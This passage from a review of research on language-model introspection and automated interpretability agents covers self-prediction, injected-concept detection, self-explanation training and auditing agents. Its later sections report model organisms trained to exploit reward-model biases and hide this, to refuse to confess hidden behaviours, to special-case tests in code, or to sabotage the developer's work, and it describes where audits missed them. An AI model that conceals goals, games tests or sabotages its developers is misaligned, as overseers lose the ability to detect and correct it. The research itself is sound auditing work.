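The models also learned to estimate how likely their different answers were, although the training examples included only the most likely answer. For example, a model that would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should give a 70% probability that the second letter of its answer is "a". Training reduced the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o's cross-trained predictions. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour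 by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although this training included no questions about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by internally generating the answer it would give, "Fuji", and then takes the second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would satisfy their first requirement, but not the second, because the model would only be answering the original question and processing the answer, which would give it no information about why it answers "Fuji" and not "Everest".

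Self-simulation would also explain where the method fails. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, presumably because they can't compose a whole text before writing the first word. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This is probably the most important negative result for self-explanation, because the user's question is the kind of influence that models left out of their explanations in the hint experiments.

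Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer another explanation for the positive results. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. To separate similarity from introspection, they used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's actual preference between the two is

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

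They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can observe its own preferences, its answers should match its own Δ more closely than they match the Δ of a nearly identical model.

Researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, each model's answers matched its own preferences no better than they matched the preferences of the most similar models. The correlation between a model's answers and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same on four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions.

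These findings don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. But they cast doubt on the size of the self-prediction advantage, because Binder's comparison models were not closely related to the models they predicted. The obvious next experiment is to take a model identical to Llama except for its random initialization and train it to predict Llama's behavior. If it also got about 48% right, Llama's advantage would come from what the two models share, not from observing itself.

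### Reporting preferences acquired in training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for something closer to a reason. They invented shopping preferences for 100 characters, so that Macbeth chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each character gives five attributes random weights between −100 and 100, and picks the option with the higher total

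U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is an attribute on a standard scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor space a weight of −40. Ignoring the other three attributes, a condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 gets 40 − 8 = 32, so he takes the first.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never on the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the weights the trained models actually used.

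| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as the explanation. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they never saw choices and reports in the same conversation. People have reached about 0.80 at best in similar studies. Training on correct reports also helped the models describe preferences they already had, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This improvement is harder to interpret because those preferences weren't random, so general knowledge of what people like could account for some of it.

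Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. However, the model has privileged access only relative to someone who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can collect many of its choices can estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. It's also unclear whether the models observe anything when they report the weights. While learning from the choices, a model might also have learned the separate fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings, and it could repeat this without using the process that makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect.

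In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked inside the network. They repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and compared two stages of it. At the earlier stage, the model's choices already followed the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included any reports. The model had evidently learned to make the choices long before it could describe them.

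How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where the network stores them. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning one layer after another, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the accurate model than in the inaccurate one. They suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can only use preferences stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter version, which normally doesn't learn to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

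They also estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that the model only repeats a separate fact, and the test doesn't require anyone to know whether a report is true. But the 64 models aren't very independent, because all the accurate ones started from the same late stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the same early stage. The link between choices and reports is also easily lost. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those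 choices. Sharing components also doesn't satisfy Singh and colleagues' second requirement, since a model could use one stored preference for both tasks without representing it as the cause of its choice.

### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed a model's activations directly, so that the model couldn't get the answer from the text. To find a vector for "bread", for instance, he took the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector to its activations at a chosen strength.

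With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own words. None of the standard Claude models reported noticing anything in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. One was that the vectors make the model say yes to any question, but they didn't do so for unrelated questions. Another was that the vectors make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to notice it is the easiest way to bring it up. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

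The controls are convincing, but the ability is unreliable. The model failed in four out of five trials even with the best settings, and its success depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 responses suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that details in the successful reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be confabulated.

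*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) again found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and found that no single linear confound explains the ability. The ability was strongest when models spoke as the assistant character that developers train them to play, so it seems to come largely from that training. But the same training can also hide it. Theia Vogel, in *qwen introspection* (2025), reports that a small open model denied noticing anything when simply asked, and had to be prompted more carefully. Other replications suggest that models often detect that something is wrong but can't identify it, and then guess a common, concrete word such as "apple".

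Singh and colleagues object that a correct answer in Lindsey's experiment doesn't show whether the model detected a change to its activations or just something unusual, because both are present in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but injected nothing into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, but they also frequently reported an injection in the new trials. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that there was no manipulation.

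This is strong evidence that these two models don't recognize an injection as an injection. It's weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the Claude models could often repeat a sentence correctly and name an unrelated word that he had injected while they read it, so they don't always confuse injected content with the text. Even a general sense that something is unusual would depend on the model's internal state, and Singh and colleagues agree that the injection design meets their first requirement.

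*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported that eight open models could not observe their own internal states. Ferrara altered an activation, an attention component or a sparse autoencoder feature in some runs, left other runs alone, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection rating than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so a model that always says yes scores 0.5. The eight models together scored 0.5007.

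The models did contain information about the changes to their activations, however. Probes on two of the models identified altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and a model trained on such reports classified all 200 test runs correctly. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it stated less confidence in that answer when Ferrara had altered its activations, and the confidence ratings alone scored 0.647. He concludes that the failure occurs in turning the internal state into words, and that developers who want this information should read activations instead of asking the model.

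Model size may explain the difference in results, since Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters, while the open models that passed Lindsey's test in Singh and colleagues' experiments had 32 and 70 billion. The kind of alteration may matter too, since Lindsey found that even Opus 4.1 rarely noticed random vectors.

Training can give small models this ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to name briefly injected concepts, including some that weren't used in training. Ferrara also cites work that trained models to report behaviours researchers had implanted in them, which is closer to what an auditor needs. Singh and colleagues warn that such training might install a new detector rather than reveal a general ability to introspect. An auditor may not need a general ability, but would have to test the detector on the kind of hidden behaviour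 it's supposed to report, because a detector that works on injected concepts may not work on that behaviour.

### Training models to explain themselves

Barez and colleagues list models that interpret themselves as one of six research directions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests most directly whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B as the target and fine-tuned several models, including a copy of the target, to describe its features. Each fine-tuned model received a feature's direction in place of a word and learned to reproduce that feature's label from the website Neuronpedia.

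They then tested the explainers on new features, using a judge model to compare the descriptions with the existing labels. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which none had been trained on, and scored those descriptions by how well they predicted where in a text the direction would be active. The table gives both scores out of 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
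|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations translated first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target was a much better explainer than Qwen or the far larger Llama 70B, especially of whole activations. This supports the idea that a capable outsider can't fully replace the model itself. But the target's close relatives did about as well, and Llama 70B improved a great deal when the researchers first trained a simple conversion from the target's activations to Llama's. Success therefore seems to depend on whether the explainer represents concepts in the same way as the target. Singh and colleagues attribute the target's advantage to the architecture, because a model already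 works in its own representational space and an outsider needs a translation.

This advantage is still useful in practice. A copy of the target needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method in the table's last row, which looks up the most similar known feature. But the explainer receives a direction as input, much as a verbalizer does, so it can do the task without observing its own processing at that moment. It also learns from automated labels, so it will probably reproduce their errors.

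A further worry is that training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so its explanations may describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found in June that this needn't happen. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if a hint were removed from the question, and trained it on the correct explanations for its original version. The training minimized

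(error on the explanations) + λ × (change in the model's ordinary answers)

The second term discourages the model from changing its behaviour, but some change occurs anyway. Guo and colleagues examined the cases where the original and trained models behaved differently and so had different correct explanations. In the hint task, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of these cases. The figure was 82% in a task on flattering moral judgements and 63% in a task on refusals that depend on the user's stated role. This is surprising because no training example described the new behaviour.

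Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues think the explanations have to agree reasonably well with the model's behaviour throughout training, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, provides evidence against this.

They also replaced activations at many points in the network and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second term. As with Atkinson and colleagues' models, the explanations seem to rely on the same internal states as the behaviour. This is encouraging for the hint problem, because the model learns to state an influence that untrained models often leave out. However, the model could produce the same result through self-simulation, by working out what it would answer without the hint and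 reporting that. It would then know that the hint changes its answer, but not how.

### Noticing a state and knowing the mechanism

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model can detect a real internal state and still be wrong about its cause. He asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually apologized for an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the forced reply, it more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector afterwards, during his follow-up question, had no similar effect, so the model must have been using information about its earlier state. But it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, when the actual cause was Lindsey's injection.

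Lindsey thinks all these abilities probably come from several narrow circuits, such as one that detects anomalies and another that checks whether a word fits what the model was about to output. None of these circuits would require an overview of how the network works.

Another, more general obstacle is that although a model can use information from its activations at earlier tokens, no part of the network receives a description of the weights, which determine how one activation leads to the next. So even if Haiku could correctly report that "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" were both active when it added 36 and 59, the report would not show whether Haiku had used them to get 95.

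Identifying which features mattered requires knowing what would have happened without them. A model can sometimes predict this for changes to its prompt, as Guo and colleagues' model did for hints, because its training data includes many prompts with and without such additions. It doesn't include comparable examples of what happens when one of the model's internal components is removed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tries to provide such examples by training models to predict how their answers change when researchers replace some of their activations, and again finds that models predict this better for themselves than for other models. A model that could do this reliably would be giving mechanistic explanations, but the researchers first had to run the interventions to train the model and check its predictions.

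## AI research agents tested on models with known answers

An interpreter model can also run the interventions itself. An interpretability agent is a language model that repeatedly reads results, proposes hypotheses to explain them, picks a tool, runs an experiment and revises its hypotheses. Researchers mostly check whether such agents reach correct conclusions by testing them on target models whose workings or flaws are already known.

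### How an agent investigates one attention head

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from a typical run, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head moves its own information between positions in the text. GPT-2 Small's task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, the correct completion of "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

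The agent had three main tools. One shows which earlier words a head attends to. The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token, skipping any later layers. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's predictions change.

In the starting results, the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. When Gregory was the giver, "Joseph" got 0.81 of the head's attention. The agent proposed five hypotheses about what the head attends to: the recipient of a gift, the other person in any situation, whoever comes first in "X and Y", a name at a certain position, or some combination of these. It then wrote prompts for which these hypotheses made different predictions. One prompt, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", involved no gift, and others swapped the names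 or added a third person. After more rounds, including patching, the agent concluded that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and makes the model more likely to output that person's name. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16.

That is close to the published account, which calls this a "name mover" head. But the agent's final report also contains weaker claims. The agent wrote that patching didn't transfer specific names, which fits poorly with the head's published role of copying names. It also wrote that the head's specialization "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions are reciprocal, though no experiment had tested this.

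FIND, a benchmark from 2023, tests how well interpreters describe black-box functions. MAIA, an agent from 2024, generated and edited pictures to see which ones activated particular neurons in image models. The 2026 agents work on the features and circuits of language models.

### Do experiments improve labels?

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies the loop to feature labels. The agent starts from a label written in one pass. It writes 12 texts on which the feature should be active and 12 similar ones on which it shouldn't, measures the real activations, and scores the label on seven measures. Then it rewrites the label to fix whatever scored worst. One feature's first label was about knowledge and technical troubleshooting. The tests showed that the feature responded to informal French, and every refined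 label included this. If very different labels keep scoring equally well, the agent reports that the feature has several meanings.

A refined label ranked first for 64% of features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weak evidence that refinement helps, because each original label competed with up to four refined ones. With five equally good labels, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent had also revised its labels to do well on the same measures that ranked them, and the Claude figure comes from only 60 features. Cases like the French feature are more convincing because they show which mistake the experiments corrected.

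Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found no gain from their agent. It scored 82%, while Delphi, an automated labelling tool that runs no experiments, scored 84%. Explanations written by human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer the model, scored 58%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling. It might also mean that the test favours the way language models phrase labels. In either case, the test could hardly show that another agent was better.

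Agents may be more useful for choosing which feature to look at, since most labelling methods start with a feature that somebody has already chosen. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", compares activations across different kinds of text, and keeps 0.2% to 4% of its initial candidates. The features it kept were more active on the requested kind of text than on random text, both for language families and for topics such as code. This doesn't show that the search found every relevant feature, or that the target model uses the ones it found.

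### Agreement with human experts

A natural way to test an agent on circuits is to have it repeat research people have already done. Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses, each of which lists a circuit's components and groups them by role.

| Task and model | Example | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | "… John gave a drink to" (Mary) | 18 | 6 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | The same | 14 | 7 |
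| Later year, GPT-2 Small | "… from the year 1732 to the year 17" (anything above 32) | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | "The Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" (O) | 8 | 3 |
| Colours, GPT-2 Medium | "What color is the pencil?" (blue) | 27 | 3 |
| Boxes, LLaMA-7B | "Box F contains the" (apple) | 64 | 4 |

The agent was given the circuit's components and had to explain what each one does. It analysed them one at a time, with about 14 tool calls each, and Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each description to the closest published one. The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match.

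The match is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the judge is answering a multiple-choice question. In the task about years, one of the two published groups contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so a judge could get nearly every component right just by noticing whether its description mentions attending to earlier words.

The expert answers also aren't always right. The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the task about boxes, the experts put 40 heads in a group that fetches the correct object. On 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to the correct object 90% of the time and another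 did so 2% of the time. An agent that described the second head accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. Haklay and colleagues ran a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, and it scored about as well as the agent. They consider the agent's ability to test its hypotheses on new prompts a real advantage that the scoring can't measure. They may be right, but the scores are also consistent with the extra experiments adding nothing on these six tasks.

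The agent may also have known the answers beforehand. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe what it knew about the circuit for the Mary and John task without running any experiments. It listed most of the circuit, including all three name mover heads by layer and number, and GPT-5 recalled parts of it too. This knowledge would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For the task about boxes, Claude said it didn't recognize the circuit but guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Because there are so few well-known circuits, a model can guess much of an answer by knowing what interpretability researchers tend to find.

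To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. At noise level α, each tool returned

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α went above 0.7. An agent that was only reciting the published circuit would have been unaffected, so the experiments mattered. The stability at lower levels could come from recall or from sensible use of noisy data. Suppose a head gives the right name 0.8 of its attention in every prompt. At α = 0.7, the right name still gets about 0.24, while shuffling gives some other word about 0.56. If that other word differs from prompt to prompt, the right name is the only word that stands out in every prompt.

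### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither experts nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, putting one head's weights in place of the other's should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies, so they swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

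distance = ½ (√JSD for the first swap + √JSD for the second swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, and it is zero if they don't move at all.

An agent's groups should then contain heads that are close together. The standard measure of this is the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score is

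s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A head at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group scores (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. If the agent had mistakenly put it in that other group, it would score −0.6. The table shows the average score over all the heads in a circuit.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
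| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were clearly better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts'. Its best runs beat the experts on three of the five tasks. Because the test needs no expert answers, a researcher could use it to pick the best run for a circuit that nobody has studied. However, the experts' groups also score low on a scale that goes up to 1. Either the experts grouped the heads rather loosely, or heads with the same role often can't replace each other.

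The test evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the right heads but described their role wrongly would get full marks. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems.

### Circuits built from known programs

Building networks whose workings are known from the start also avoids the problems of faulty experts and recall. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers from an existing collection. Each began as a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made its weights look more natural but kept each part's role. In the "x" example, an MLP in the first layer marks every "x", and an attention head in the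 second layer averages the marks. The 84 transformers have 163 such components in total, and the programs give the correct role of each.

Khan and colleagues' agent observes a component, states a hypothesis, writes code for an intervention to test it, and gets up to three attempts before it has to move on. They ran versions of the agent powered by four different language models. They also tested three of these versions on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

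| Model running the agent | Right category of role | Description score (0 to 1) | Overall task identified | Correct on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The first column overstates how well the agents did, because there are only five categories and 72 of the 163 components belong to the same one. Always choosing that category would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are a better measure, and they are mediocre for networks this small.

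The agents mostly went wrong after forming a hypothesis. In a hand-checked sample, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but the planned experiments often tested only part of the claim. One agent guessed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disable a neuron and see whether performance fell, which would show whether the neuron matters but not whether the MLP combines information from earlier words. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but 48% of its attempts to run code ended in an error.

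Khan and colleagues also removed the testing step, so that the agent's first hypothesis became its answer. Claude's description score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45. The agents evidently got most of their correct answers by looking at activations and examples and making a good guess. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, is a starker example. On 31 of the circuits, it identified the overall task as often as the specialized agent did, even though it ran an intervention in only 15 of them and never loaded the network in four.

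A good guess is often enough on these small circuits, but it wasn't on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, where human raters judged seven of Gemini's ten descriptions wrong. Some heads in that circuit look important through the logit lens because the answer is visible in their output, but removing them makes little difference. Gemini often treated such signals as causes, which is the same mistake as finding a carry with a probe and concluding that the model uses it. Gemini had also written the best descriptions on the synthetic circuits, so success there didn't predict success on an ordinary model. The test covered only one circuit with ten components, and Khan and colleagues worked out the reference answers themselves, but the gap between one correct description and eight is large.

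### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Developers usually care more about whether a model has a dangerous flaw than about what each head does. To test whether an auditor could find such a flaw, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built the best-known of these models in 2025. Part of a chatbot's training rewards answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly, and a reward model can have biases. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 such biases. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes that contain chocolate to a harmful aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditor succeeds by discovering the common cause of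 these behaviors, which is that the model exploits biases the documents attributed to reward models. Three of four human teams succeeded.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent won 13% of the time, and it often lost because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than the agent would achieve on a model it had never seen. A different agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations at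 once, found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models, but people then had to review a large number of transcripts.

In those experiments, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents, and it may then have been mainly a complicated way to search for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text, and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it had no information about the auditing game, so the agent couldn't simply recall the answer.

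Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations along the response. Some of these descriptions labelled the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder didn't help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

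This is a real advance on the 2025 agents, and probably the best evidence so far that an AI interpreter can help uncover something a model conceals. But the conditions were favourable, and an auditor couldn't count on all of them. The verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had in effect already been trained on the Oxford documents, though an auditor of a new model could arrange that too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also placed the autoencoder just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders placed two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but never the general idea. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to use.

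The agents also didn't find significantly more of the individual biases. The autoencoder mostly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to its cause. When an agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it did well without any interpretability tool, because it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They seemed to expect the problem to come from the later stages and mainly looked there.

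### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model organism may not work on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to 2% and 1%.

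The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in each set of runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts for sampling from the target in unusual ways, without looking inside the network. These included giving the target raw text to continue (58.0%), having it write the user's next message (53.2%) and supplying the first words of its answer (51.6%). Having the target write the user's message exposed its favouritism towards Anthropic, because it invented users who worked there and the agent then checked how the target treated them.

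Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, its success rate was three to four percentage points lower with the tools than without them. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools. On one model, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and one with chat alone. But two of the prompting tools led to 15 successes on the same model.

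Sheshadri and colleagues attribute these disappointing results partly to a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces the right evidence but the agent fails to use it. For example, one model secretly wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Tools also distracted the agents. Steering a target model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads, which lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

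Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 are now available, and natural language autoencoders came out after they published. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what the best agent with the best tools could do today, but they show that a tool needs testing with the agent that will use it, and on several kinds of model.

### From planted flaws to unknown ones

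All 56 models in AuditBench have a flaw, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, the model may have no serious flaw, and a false accusation has major consequences. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to those conditions by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models without knowing which was which, and he identified them all correctly.

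The agent's own summaries and average scores would have exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two and almost always flagged it in the individual transcripts, but lost it when condensing thousands of transcripts into a report. The saboteurs were also harder to pick out because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, in ways unrelated to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The result is therefore reassuring about crude sabotage but provides little evidence about careful sabotage.

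Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a flaw that emerges over a long training run might be more spread out. Some evidence supports this worry. Anthropic chose three interpretability tools that had each helped in earlier auditing games, but they didn't help agents predict whether a given change would alter a model's behaviour. The absence of a planted flaw may not explain this result, because the task differs from an audit in other ways too, but a tool that helps in auditing games evidently doesn't help with every task.

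An agent that finds nothing provides even less information. If it finds 58% of planted behaviours, it misses 42% of them, but its miss rate for natural flaws could be much higher or lower, because nobody has a representative set of natural flaws to test it on. The agent is also a trained model, so its explanations may be misleading too, either through error or because of a flaw of its own.

An agent can also find a flaw without explaining how it works. In the game with the chocolate recipes, an agent won by establishing that the model had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon. It didn't have to show that this knowledge causes the model to add chocolate. The model could represent the Oxford study and still add chocolate because of a habit it learned separately in the second stage of training. To test whether the knowledge is the cause, an agent would have to suppress the model's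 representation of reward-model bias and see whether the model still adds chocolate.

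## Evidence from audits of real models before release

A model audited before release has no deliberately planted flaw, so developers can't check their findings against a known answer. They need separate evidence, which can come from the training data, a second interpretability method or a change to the prompt. The most detailed published cases come from Anthropic, which used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Some findings from these audits are much better supported than others.

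### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the verbalizer's descriptions for one of these conversations and found references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model seemed to have fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

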